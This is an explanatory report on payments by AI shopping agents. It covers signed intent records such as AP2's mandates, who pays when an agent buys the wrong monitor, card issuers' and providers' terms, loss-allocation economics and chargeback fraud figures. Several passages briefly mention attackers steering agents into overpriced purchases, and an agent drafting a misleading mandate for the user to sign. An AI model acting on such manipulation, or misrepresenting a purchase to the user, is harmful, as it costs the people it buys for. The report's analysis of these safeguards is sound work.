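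She could have avoided most of this loss by telling her agent to buy only returnable products. Suppose a returnable version of the monitor costs $300 and posting it back costs $15. She pays $20 more than for the final-sale version if the agent chooses correctly, but loses only $15 instead of $280 if it chooses wrongly. The returnable version is the better choice if the agent's chance of error is above about 7% (20 / 285). If she could resell an unwanted monitor for $150, the threshold rises to about 15%.

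## Records of what the user told the agent to buy

A buyer who has no right to cancel must persuade the shop, the bank or the agent provider that the order did not match her instructions, which the shop and the bank never saw. TinyFish points out that a log can show that an action happened without showing that anyone authorised it, so the agent's activity log may not resolve the dispute.

Several companies are therefore developing intent records, which are stored, usually signed, statements of what the user told the agent to buy and within what limits. One of the most detailed public designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins.

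### When the user approves the order

Version 0.2 of AP2 divides the record into two "mandates", according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The checkout mandate covers the purchase, including the products and quantities, and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the user's wallet (the service that supplies her card details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. The first version of AP2 had three mandates, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, so older descriptions don't match the current one.

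Each mandate carries a digital signature, a code the signer computes from the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if the text has changed since it was signed.

When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout listing the products and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model. This could be a wallet app or a separate part of the agent's own app.
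3. The user reads the mandates and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the basket, and its processor checks the payment mandate.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

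Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the shop's checkout. Any change to the checkout produces a different hash, so nobody can use the buyer's approval of a $280 monitor to pay for something else.

### When the user is absent

A user who wants her agent to buy shoes once the price drops below $100 can't approve the basket in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. Instead, she signs "open" mandates that limit what the agent may buy. The agent must first state its interpretation of her request, which she confirms on the trusted surface.

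The open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as early as the task allows. Once the agent has found a suitable basket, it drafts "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. It then presents them with the user's open mandates.

An open checkout mandate can limit the shops, products and quantities. An open payment mandate can limit the amount, payees, cards, dates, number of repeat purchases and total budget. The shop checks the checkout limits, while the wallet and, where it takes part, the network check the payment limits. If any of them doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must treat that limit as not met. A shop that can't confirm a limit can send the purchase back to the user for direct approval.

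These checks should work well against two of the five kinds of agent error. A $340 payment fails if the limit is $300. Duplicate orders also become less likely, because the agent must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate without a signed rejection of the first. If a checkout page freezes, the agent has to wait for a receipt instead of ordering another monitor.

### A record for the monitor

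Suppose the monitor buyer asks for "a good 27-inch monitor that works with my laptop, $300 at most" and lets the agent buy it while she is at work. The agent finds two candidates and drafts the open mandates. In simplified form, with invented products and shops, they might look like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
Acceptable items   M27-A (27-inch monitor, A series)
                   M27-B (27-inch monitor, B series)
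Quantity           1
Allowed shops      Screen Shop, Desk Depot
Agent's key        public key of her shopping agent
Expires            1 December 2026, 21:00

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
Amount             at most 30,000 US cents
Allowed payees     Screen Shop, Desk Depot
Allowed card       card ending 4242
Linked to          hash of the checkout mandate above
Agent's key        public key of her shopping agent
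Expires            1 December 2026, 21:00

Both signed with the user's key after a fingerprint check
```

That afternoon, the agent buys the M27-B from Screen Shop for $280 on final sale. The order passes every check because the product is on the list, the quantity is one, the shop is allowed and the price of 28,000 cents is below the limit of 30,000. But the monitor lacks the port she needs.

The agent made its mistake before she signed, when it turned "works with my laptop" into two product codes. A draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, uses the term "intent drift" for a similar problem, in which a user's constraints change as systems translate the request into commands. Her signature proves that she approved this list, but not that the agent understood her request or that she knew which ports the M27-B has. The record may weaken her claim, because she signed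 a document that names the wrong monitor.

AP2 presents signed mandates as a protection against agents that "hallucinate" purchases. They protect against purchases outside the limits the user signed. If the limits themselves are wrong, her only protection is to read them before signing, and she could easily overlook the port there too.

How much of her request can a machine check against the order?

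| What she asked for | What the record contains | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 at most | A maximum of 30,000 cents | Yes, from the order total |
| One monitor | A quantity of 1 | Yes |
| 27 inches | Product codes and titles | Yes, if each size has its own code or the order states the size |
| Works with her laptop | Only the codes the agent chose | Only with data on the ports of both the monitor and the laptop |
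| Good | Nothing | No, and people could disagree about it too |

Checking an order against the record catches a wrong size only if the agent recorded the right one. In AP2's sample record, a women's size 9 shoe has its own product code, so a shop can't substitute a size 8 without failing the check. But if a man asks for a UK size 8 and the agent records the code for a US size 8, the check will accept only the wrong size.

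A future version of the monitor record could include the port. AP2 lets developers add new types of limit by defining a name, a data format and a rule for checking each one. A "required port" limit could let the shop compare the laptop's port with the monitor's specifications. The agent would still have to identify the laptop correctly, and shops would have to support the new limit. A shop that didn't recognise the limit would have to reject the order or ask the user to approve it.

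The word "good" has no such solution. The user could replace it with "at least 4.5 stars", which a machine can check, but a highly rated monitor may still be a poor choice for her. Steered purchases cause the same problem, since a monitor can be overpriced by $60 and still comply with every limit. AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent attackers from manipulating an agent, and rely on the limits to cap the damage.

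### What other schemes record

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots. Visa lists three kinds of information an agent can send: a statement that it wants to look up or buy a specific product, data on whether the shop already knows the customer, and optional payment details. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop checks the agent's signature to confirm that the request is authentic and unaltered. The monitor's seller would learn that a trusted agent wanted the M27-B, but not that the user needed it to work with her laptop.

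Visa collects the user's instructions through a separate service, Visa Intelligent Commerce. A developer guide from Bank of America lists the fields an instruction must contain, including a description, an expiry time and a spending limit above which the payment should be declined. According to Visa, the user authenticates the instruction with a passkey, a login stored on her device, and the agent can then pay through a shop's ordinary web form. The shop doesn't have to support a new protocol, which is useful while most agent orders still go through store pages. The description could include her words about the laptop, but the spending limit would be much easier to enforce with software.

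Mastercard's programme for agent payments is called Agent Pay. In March, Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard would add an intent record called Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, describes three signed layers:

- a credential that identifies the user and lasts about a year
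- the user's instruction, which lasts between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone
- the agent's final purchase, which lasts about five minutes.

Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant. Product name, brand, colour and size are only context, so the agent could buy a monitor of the wrong size and still pass the enforceable checks.

Luke Gebb, head of innovation at the card issuer American Express, told Digital Commerce 360 that a registered agent shares the cardholder's request with the company, which may use it to help resolve later problems. Merchants can also choose to share the contents of the cart. American Express could then compare the two, for example if a cardholder asked for green shoes and the cart contained red ones.

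EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express, has focused on instructions that stay active over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $260, a $60 order exceeds the limit but looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the running total. AP2 also has a budget limit, but whoever checks it must keep track of earlier payments.

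EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework on 1 September proposing "Intent Services", which would let authorised companies register, retrieve and manage a user's instructions before, during and after a purchase. These services could also help when instructions change, because a dispute may depend on what the agent was allowed to do at the time of the purchase (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, 2026). The draft does not require anyone to adopt the services. Consultation on it closed on 30 September.

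Shopify, which provides software for online shops, announced on 25 November that merchants would get more evidence to contest chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Merchants can use such evidence in representment, their reply to a chargeback.

| Scheme | What it records or supplies | Main recipients | Does it state how to decide a dispute? |
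|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits, the final purchase and receipts | Shop, wallet, processor, sometimes the network | No, only how to check the records |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature and purpose, customer recognition, optional payment data | Shop | No rule in Visa's description |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The user's identity, her instruction and the agent's final purchase | Shop and network | No, the draft excludes disputes |
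| American Express | The user's request and, optionally, the cart | American Express | It promises to cover some agent errors, but Gebb described no test for identifying them |
| EMVCo draft | Standing instructions and their current status | Authorised companies | No rule in EMVCo's announcement |
| Shopify | Extra evidence on agent orders | Merchants | No, banks and card networks decide |

### What a dispute would still have to settle

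AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to check mandates before using them as evidence. Whoever reviews the dispute repeats the original checks, recomputes the checkout hash and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate. This shows that the records are genuine and belong to the same purchase. The specification doesn't cover how the reviewer should decide the case, how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them.

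A genuine record can show what went wrong without showing who should pay. Suppose a wallet approves a $340 payment against a $300 limit. The mandates prove that the wallet should have refused it, but the shop charged the agreed price, so no card network reason code clearly fits. TinyFish cites an Associated Press report that Visa recognises this problem in the "middle", where both the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing look valid.

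In the case of the M27-B monitor, the mandates help the shop because it can show the bank a signed list that includes the monitor, which is stronger evidence than a delivery record. Intent records could therefore reduce false claims that a user never ordered something, but they would do little for a user whose agent misunderstood her.

### If the agent writes the record

Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandates. If it misunderstood the user, the record will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the order will match the record. The mandates also don't have to contain the user's original words. In a dispute over the monitor's port, she would want to show the bank that she asked for a monitor that works with her laptop, but that request may be recorded only in her chat history with the agent provider.

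AP2 allows either the user or the agent provider to sign the record. The user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. If the provider signs instead, it uses its own key, and shops and wallets trust it to obtain the user's approval. This is simpler because nobody has to issue the user a credential first, but it means that the company whose agent may have made the mistake also vouches for what the user approved.

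The designers' main reply is to separate the agent from the approval screen. The trusted surface can't use a language model, and the provider must prevent the agent from using the signing key without that surface. This should stop an agent from inventing an approval if the provider has built the separation properly. The agent could still draft a misleading list that the user then approves.

Signing the instruction with a credential the provider doesn't control gives better protection against a dishonest provider. In Mastercard's design, the user's device signs it. American Express and Visa can also hold a copy outside the provider's systems, which would make it harder for the provider to change the record after a complaint. But both normally receive the instruction through the agent's software, so their copy may contain the agent's misunderstanding of what the user asked for.

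The user may also have trouble getting the evidence. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate in a dispute. Either could have reasons not to help the user, and the specification leaves automatic retrieval of the record for later.

### What banks and sellers learn about the user

An intent record can reveal more than an ordinary order. The record for the blood pressure monitor includes a second product, a second shop and the most the user was willing to pay. If the user had asked for a monitor suitable for use during pregnancy, the record could also reveal a pregnancy, which the purchase alone would not.

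AP2 and Verifiable Intent limit this through selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal some parts of a signed record and show the rest only as hashes. Screen Shop can therefore see that the M27-B was acceptable without seeing the M27-A or Desk Depot. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes so the shop can't count the alternatives the user considered.

Splitting the record also helps keep her $300 limit from the shop, because the shop receives the checkout mandate and the limit is in the payment mandate. However, the shop's payment processor may see the limit, and some shops process their own payments. Such a shop has already signed its price by the time it sees the limit, so it can't raise the price of this order to $300, but it could remember her limit the next time she shops there.

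These protections are weaker once there is a dispute, because the reviewer has to put the two mandates back together. Fourez argues that companies can verify transaction details without exposing sensitive information beyond the dispute process. American Express's approach discloses more from the start, because the issuer receives the cardholder's request before any dispute.

Leaving the user's original message out of the mandate protects her privacy, but that message may be the best proof that the agent misunderstood her. As a compromise, the app could keep the message on her device and put only its hash in the mandate, with random characters mixed in so that nobody, including the shop and the bank, could work out the wording. If the monitor arrived with the wrong port, she could reveal the message, and the bank could confirm that nobody had changed it since she signed the mandate.

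## Who pays for an agent's mistake

At present, the user or the shop usually pays when an agent buys the wrong monitor. The company whose software made the mistake rarely does, even when a signed record proves the agent's error.

### The $280 monitor in four cases

The loss includes more than the price, because posting, inspecting and arguing about the monitor also cost money. The amounts below are assumptions:

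- The shop paid its supplier $220 for the monitor, plus $12 for delivery and $8 in card fees that it doesn't get back after a refund. It makes $40 if the sale stands.
- The user could resell the monitor for $150.
- A return costs her $15 in postage. It costs the shop $50 in inspection and lost resale value.
- A chargeback costs the shop a $20 fee and $20 of staff time. Handling any claim costs the issuer $25.
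- Reselling the monitor, returning it or filing a claim each takes the user an hour, which she values at $20.

The table compares each outcome with never having placed the order.

| What happens | User | Shop | Issuer | Agent provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sale stands and she resells the monitor | −$150 | +$40 | $0 | $0 | −$110 |
| The shop takes the monitor back | −$35 | −$70 | $0 | $0 | −$105 |
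| A fraud chargeback succeeds and she resells the monitor | +$110 | −$280 | −$25 | $0 | −$195 |
| The issuer's guarantee pays and she resells the monitor | +$110 | +$40 | −$305 | $0 | −$155 |

The agent provider loses nothing in any of the four cases. It would lose money only if the user cancelled her subscription, or if she or the issuer won a claim against the provider.

Returning the monitor saves only $5 overall compared with reselling it, and mostly moves the loss from the user to the shop. The chargeback is the most expensive outcome, and the shop needs the profit from seven ordinary sales to make up for it. If the user had sent the monitor back before disputing the charge, the shop would have lost $110 instead of $280.

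In the last two cases, the user ends up better off than if she had never ordered, because she gets the full price back and can still sell the monitor. A guarantor could avoid this by asking for the monitor or deducting its resale value, which would reduce the payout to $130.

### American Express's promise to pay

American Express has promised to bear some of these losses. It announced this on 14 April, along with a developer kit for agent payments (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). Asked about the cost, Luke Gebb of American Express said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more spending to its network. The promise was also cheap at the time because agents were making few purchases. Gebb said there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent shopping as transactions.

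American Express' *The next generation of commerce* outlines terms for US credit cards that the company issues itself. Cardholders would get back the full price plus other reasonable charges that result directly from an agent's error.

American Express covers an agent's mistake only if the agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit. A user who types her card number into some other agent isn't covered. Registration lets the company decide whose mistakes it insures, and it could presumably remove an agent that makes too many.

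American Express must also have received the user's purchase intent from the agent, and the user must have authenticated that intent. Eligible errors include purchases that deviate from it. The result for the monitor buyer therefore depends on what her agent sent. If it sent "27-inch monitor that works with my laptop" along with the laptop's model number, the missing port is a clear deviation. If it sent only the product code of the monitor it had picked, the purchase matches the intent and she probably gets nothing.

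She must then start a return with the shop "where possible". If the shop refuses because the sale was final, she has presumably met this requirement. If the shop accepts, American Express might owe her only the $15 postage, and the shop bears its $70 loss. The guarantee therefore costs American Express less when shops have generous return policies, while a shop whose sales are final keeps its $40 profit.

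Finally, American Express may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Many real requests mix subjective and checkable wording. If a user asks for the best monitor under $300 with a USB-C port, a reviewer can check the price and the port but not "best". The outline terms don't settle whether such a claim would succeed. A monitor that is overpriced by $60 but still under $300 violates no checkable instruction, so steered purchases would mostly fall outside the guarantee.

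Refusing claims when the user's instructions were vague has a reasonable purpose, since otherwise any disappointed customer could say the agent hadn't found the best product. It also gives users a reason to write precise instructions, although some delegate because they don't know what to specify.

Probably no one could claim under the guarantee by early December 2026. American Express's page said the company would offer it "in the future" and publish full terms and a list of registered agents later. The technical specification for registering agents was still under development in April. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Gebb calling OpenAI's wallet the first integration of the developer kit, so at least one large agent provider now meets the registration condition. But in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises to preserve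 "existing" card protections for eligible disputes, and the guarantee against agent errors is new. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

### ChatGPT Wallet, Link and the banks

OpenAI made no comparable promise when it launched ChatGPT Wallet. The merchant is the seller and handles refunds and cancellations, while the card issuer handles disputes, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the launch and its terms. The wallet accepts only US credit cards, so its users keep the wider dispute rights that US law gives credit card holders.

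The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If anything important changes before payment, the agent has to ask again. This protects a user whose agent pays $340 after she approved $300, because the payment falls outside her approval. It doesn't protect a user who approves a screen showing the wrong monitor.

She could try to claim from OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI's general terms for US users offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Under a cap like that, a subscriber who had paid $240 over the year couldn't recover the full $280 even if she proved OpenAI was at fault.

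Stripe's payment service, Link, is much more explicit about agent error. It makes users responsible for their agents' purchases, even when the agent selects a different product, merchant or option than they intended, and tells them to contact the agent platform about such errors. Link may refund charges that are duplicated, unauthorised, made after the user disconnected the agent, or made without the user's biometric approval. Users must ask within 120 days, and the refund can't exceed $500 per transaction.

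| | American Express (announced) | ChatGPT Wallet | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the wrong product | Refund if the purchase deviates from the authenticated intent | Merchant's return policy or a card dispute | User pays, or asks the agent platform |
| Duplicate charge | Ordinary dispute, or the guarantee if the second order deviates from the intent | Merchant refund or a card dispute | Possible refund of up to $500 |
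| Return postage | Probably covered after an eligible error | Merchant's policy applies | Merchant's policy applies |
| Vague instruction | May be refused | No special rule in Park's summary | User pays |

Link covers the errors it can check from its own records, such as a double charge or a missing approval. It can't see the order details, so it can't tell whether a monitor has the right port. If the monitor buyer had paid through Link, the shop could point her to its final-sale terms, Link could send her to the agent platform, and a platform with terms like OpenAI's could send her back to the shop and her bank.

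*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens also now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Such terms can't remove customers' rights under federal law, but those rights often don't cover agent errors.

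In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) thinks the companies that write payment standards are badly placed to settle who pays for an agent's mistake, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Wagman founded the AI company Integria AI, but the terms of ChatGPT Wallet and Link support the point.

### How economists would allocate the loss

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem with forged cheques, stolen cards and bank errors. Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin set out three principles in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987):

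- **Loss spreading:** put the loss on a party that can divide it among many people, because one person feels a $280 loss more than thousands of people feel a few cents each.
- **Loss reduction:** put the loss on a party that can make mistakes rarer or smaller at low cost. This includes inventing better precautions, as well as using existing ones.
- **Loss imposition:** choose a rule that is cheap to apply, so that deciding who pays doesn't cost more than the loss.

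They concluded that banks should bear most consumer payment losses, with consumers liable for a limited amount.

The second principle is close to an idea in Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, and that one way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, even if that party isn't morally at fault. That party will then prevent a mistake when prevention is cheaper than compensation, and otherwise pay the compensation.

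An example with invented numbers shows how to apply this. Suppose that one provider's agents buy 100,000 monitors a year and 2% of them don't fit the user's laptop. If each of the 2,000 mistakes costs $110 in total, as in the first row of the earlier table, they cost $220,000 a year. Now compare three precautions, each of which prevents 80% of the mistakes and so saves $176,000:

- Every user spends five minutes checking the ports. At $20 an hour, this costs about $167,000.
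- Three hundred shops each spend $1,000 a year on publishing port data in a form that agents can read. This costs $300,000.
- The provider spends $50,000 a year on a compatibility check.

The provider can prevent an agent's mistakes at the lowest cost, because it can solve the problem once for everybody. If users had to prevent the mistakes themselves, they would barely break even and would lose much of the convenience of having an agent.

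Who should pay depends on the type of error. If a user asks for shoes in "size 8" without mentioning that she means UK sizes, she could easily have prevented the mistake. If a resort leaves tax out of the price on its page, the resort can fix that more easily than every agent provider can work around it. A rule that makes one party pay for every agent error will therefore sometimes make the wrong party pay.

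### The case for and against each party

The argument for making the user pay is that she chose to delegate. She gets the convenience, she writes the instructions, and she can forbid final-sale purchases. If somebody else always pays, she has less reason to write careful instructions or set limits.

However, an individual user can't easily spread the loss and may learn little from it. She might face one expensive mistake every few years, and she probably won't have read the liability terms beforehand. If she paid a small deductible, such as the first $20 of each loss, she would still have some reason to be careful, for instance by mentioning UK sizes, but an error wouldn't cost her $280.

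The shop can argue that it sold what the agent ordered. It could raise prices to cover its losses, but then customers who shop for themselves would pay for the mistakes of other people's agents. It could also refuse to sell to agents. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. More shops would probably do the same if they had to pay for agents' mistakes. The shop should still pay when a misleading or incomplete product page caused the mistake, because it is best placed to prevent that.

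Issuers and card networks are the best at spreading the loss across many purchases. If 1% of $280 purchases led to a full refund, the average cost would be $2.80 per purchase. Issuers and networks can also impose the loss cheaply, since they already have the staff and systems to move disputed money. But an issuer knows almost nothing about monitors and laptops, so making it pay would do little to stop agents from buying monitors with the wrong ports unless it could pass the cost on to the provider.

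Visa has so far talked about preventing these mistakes, not about paying for them. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that the company was changing its payment tokens and data collection to stop purchases going wrong between the customer and the merchant. Like intent records, the new data will probably help more with payments above a spending limit than with misunderstandings.

The provider has the strongest claim to be the cheapest cost avoider for most agent errors. It chooses the model, tests it, sees which mistakes recur across millions of purchases and can change the software. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments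 company owned by large banks. The position is sensible, even though banks have an obvious interest in it.

Providers have a reasonable reply about money. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, so it would be insuring goods that it earns nothing from selling. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and her agent makes ten $280 purchases. If 1% of them go wrong and each costs the provider $130 after resale, it pays an average of $13 a month, most of the subscription. At an error rate of 0.1%, it pays only $1.30. Liability would therefore push providers to reduce errors, but before they managed that, they might also restrict agents to cheap, returnable goods or ask for approval much more often. (Some users run open-source agents on their own computers, and then there may be no provider to charge.)

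These considerations favour splitting responsibility between the issuer and the agent provider. The issuer could refund the user quickly, minus a small deductible, and recover the money from the provider when the purchase violated an instruction that a reviewer can check. That would combine the issuer's ability to spread losses with the provider's ability to prevent them. Vague instructions would mostly remain the user's risk, because a dispute over whether, for example, a monitor was "good" could easily cost more than the monitor. American Express's outline resembles the refund part of this arrangement, but it doesn't mention recovering anything from the agent provider.

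### What happened with cash machines

The history of cash machines provides some evidence that liability changes how careful companies are. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks handled "phantom withdrawals", which customers said they had never made.

A New York court sided with a customer in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980) after the bank insisted she must have made the withdrawals herself. US federal rules later required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was responsible. British banks could usually deny that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers they were mistaken or lying, or that a relative must have used the card.

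Under the American rule, customers' false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, according to an estimate Anderson cited. The rule also encouraged American banks to invest in security such as cameras at cash machines. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Anderson added that British banks had spent more on security and still suffered more fraud. He thought this was because their staff knew the bank wouldn't take complaints seriously, and so became careless.

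This was an uncontrolled comparison of American and British banks, which differed in other ways too. The estimate of false claims also predates online shopping. The mechanism is still relevant to AI agents. A provider that uses its terms to reject every complaint about a wrong product has less reason to investigate, and so may not learn that its agent keeps confusing two ports. The agent provider is like the bank that ran the cash machine, in that it controls the system and holds the logs.

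Card networks later used liability deliberately to change behaviour. Wagman gives the example of chip cards. The networks made whichever side hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, starting in October 2015 in the US. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants who had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The chips prevented the fraud, but the liability rule gave merchants a reason to pay for new terminals. The rule was also easy to apply, since a terminal either accepts chips or doesn't. It is much harder to establish whether an agent took enough care over a laptop's ports.

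### Insurance for agents' errors

Wagman argues that once the law or a contract makes clear who bears a risk, insurers can price it. An insurer needs to know how often agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes lead to claims and how much each claim costs. With 100,000 insured purchases, a 1% claim rate and an average payout of $130, the insurer would expect to pay $130,000 in claims, or $1.30 per purchase, before its own costs.

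If the mistakes are independent, the risk is easy to insure because the number of claims would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. But one fault can affect thousands of users at once, and the insurer's other customers might be using the same model. Insurers would probably limit their total payout for any single fault.

By 2025, businesses could buy insurance against AI errors. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover a business's legal costs and damages if its AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. An agent provider might therefore have no claim if its software bought the wrong port 2% of the time at that assessment and still does. Other insurers have been moving away from covering such errors. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative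 AI to general liability policies.

Some American Express cards come with return protection, an older consumer benefit. Under the terms in force in 2025, it refunded up to $300 per item and $1,000 per year if the shop refused to take an item back within 90 days of purchase. In the monitor case, a cardholder with this benefit might have recovered the $280 without showing what she had told her agent, because the benefit didn't depend on anyone having made a mistake. It excluded services and tickets, so it wouldn't have helped with a badly booked flight.

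### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products without proof of negligence. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of this in difficult cases.

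The directive won't help the monitor buyer. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. According to its recitals, "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property, does not by itself trigger liability. The $280 spent on a working but unsuitable monitor is such a loss. US product liability law has a similar limit.

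The result could be different if an agent bought something that caused physical damage. Suppose it orders a power supply with the wrong voltage and the user's laptop burns out. The laptop is damaged property, so the user could claim for it against the agent's manufacturer if she shows that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive wouldn't cover the price of the power supply.

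The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, but withdrew it in 2025. A European user who wants the agent provider to pay for an unsuitable purchase therefore has to rely mainly on her contract with the provider and on national law. If the purchase is a single monitor, returning it within 14 days will nearly always be cheaper than suing.

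## Fraud and abuse of refunds and disputes

Whoever pays for agents' mistakes will also pay for some false claims. A shopper who regrets buying a monitor can say that her agent chose it by mistake, and more people will be tempted to lie this way if banks and shops readily believe them. If too many do, honest users will find it harder to get their money back.

### How common abuse is

Most of the published figures come from four sources. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025) presents work by the research firm Datos Insights. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for payment and fraud specialists, published the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026) describes a survey by the company's research arm, Javelin. The National Retail Federation estimates return fraud in the US.

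| Source | Main figures | How it got them | Who gains from a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | 261 million chargebacks in 2025, worth $33.79 billion; merchants blame first-party fraud for 21% | Forecast; survey of 840 merchants and interviews at 23 financial institutions in four countries, late 2024 | Mastercard, which sells tools to prevent chargebacks |
| Merchant Risk Council | First-party misuse is 17% of fraudulent disputes and costs merchants $82 per dispute | Survey of 1,278 merchants in 37 countries, late 2025 | Two Visa businesses that sponsored the survey and sell fraud and dispute tools |
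| Escalent | Each chargeback costs merchants $82 internally and $46 in outside fees | Survey of 200 large US merchants and 100 card issuer executives, September 2025 | Mastercard, which sponsored it |
| National Retail Federation | 9% of US returns in 2025 were fraudulent, or roughly $76 billion | Survey of retailers | Retailers that want stricter return rules, and the federation's partner Happy Returns, which sells return services |

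Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?* forecasts 286 million chargebacks for 2026, and American Banker's *As charge-backs spike, banks should avoid these 5 missteps* gives a newer Datos forecast of 359 million for 2029. Visa's figure of 106 million disputes in 2025 is closer to a count, but presumably covers only its own network. Escalent's figure of $34 billion charged back by cardholders in 2025 comes from Mastercard, so it isn't an independent estimate.

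The Datos survey's 21% estimate of first-party misuse is a share of all chargebacks, while the Merchant Risk Council's 17% is a share of fraudulent disputes only. The merchants in the Datos survey called 45% of their chargebacks fraudulent, including those that followed card theft. First-party fraud therefore made up about 47% of their fraudulent chargebacks (21 / 45), nearly three times the Merchant Risk Council's figure.

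Merchants are largely guessing how much abuse they face, because they rarely learn whether a customer lied. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), another edition of the Merchant Risk Council survey, asked merchants what percentage of fraudulent disputes they "believe are first-party misuse". The answers also depend heavily on wording. Only 41% of the fraud specialists said their company had experienced refund or policy abuse in the past year, but when another question listed specific types of abuse, such as false claims that goods never arrived, only 3% said they had suffered none of them. Just over a fifth of the merchants who saw misuse rise blamed shopping by AI agents, although agents were placing hardly any orders in late 2025.

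Broad definitions of first-party fraud also inflate the numbers. Datos includes customers who had a problem with a product and reported the legitimate purchase as fraud, and Escalent includes people who don't recognise a charge. The monitor buyer would therefore count as a first-party fraudster if her bank filed her complaint as fraud, even though her agent bought the wrong monitor. Mastercard suggests that some banks may label a dispute as fraud when no other option fits, which is likely to happen with agent errors because no reason code covers them.

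TechRadar's *Businesses globally are set to lose $15 billion in 2025* reports losses to "fraudulent chargebacks". The sum matches 45% of $33.79 billion, so it seems to include card theft as well as first-party fraud. First-party fraud alone would be about $7 billion, if those chargebacks are of average size. Mastercard wrote that processing disputes costs banks "trillions of dollars" a year, but its own figures of 261 million chargebacks at $9.08 to $10.32 each come to about $2.5 billion.

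Payment records are better evidence of trends in fraud than merchants' opinions. Chain Store Age reports that losses from fraudulent chargebacks on Adyen's payment platform fell by 20% in 2025, while the average value of a fraudulent dispute fell by 23%, so the number of disputes must have risen by about 4% (0.80 / 0.77 = 1.04). By contrast, 64% of merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey thought first-party misuse had increased, and a quarter put the increase at 25% or more. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since Adyen's may also include fraud with stolen cards.

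The drop in return fraud is also hard to interpret. The National Retail Federation put fraud at 13.7% of returns in 2023, but it was then working with a different company, Appriss Retail, so the fall to 9% may come from a change of method.

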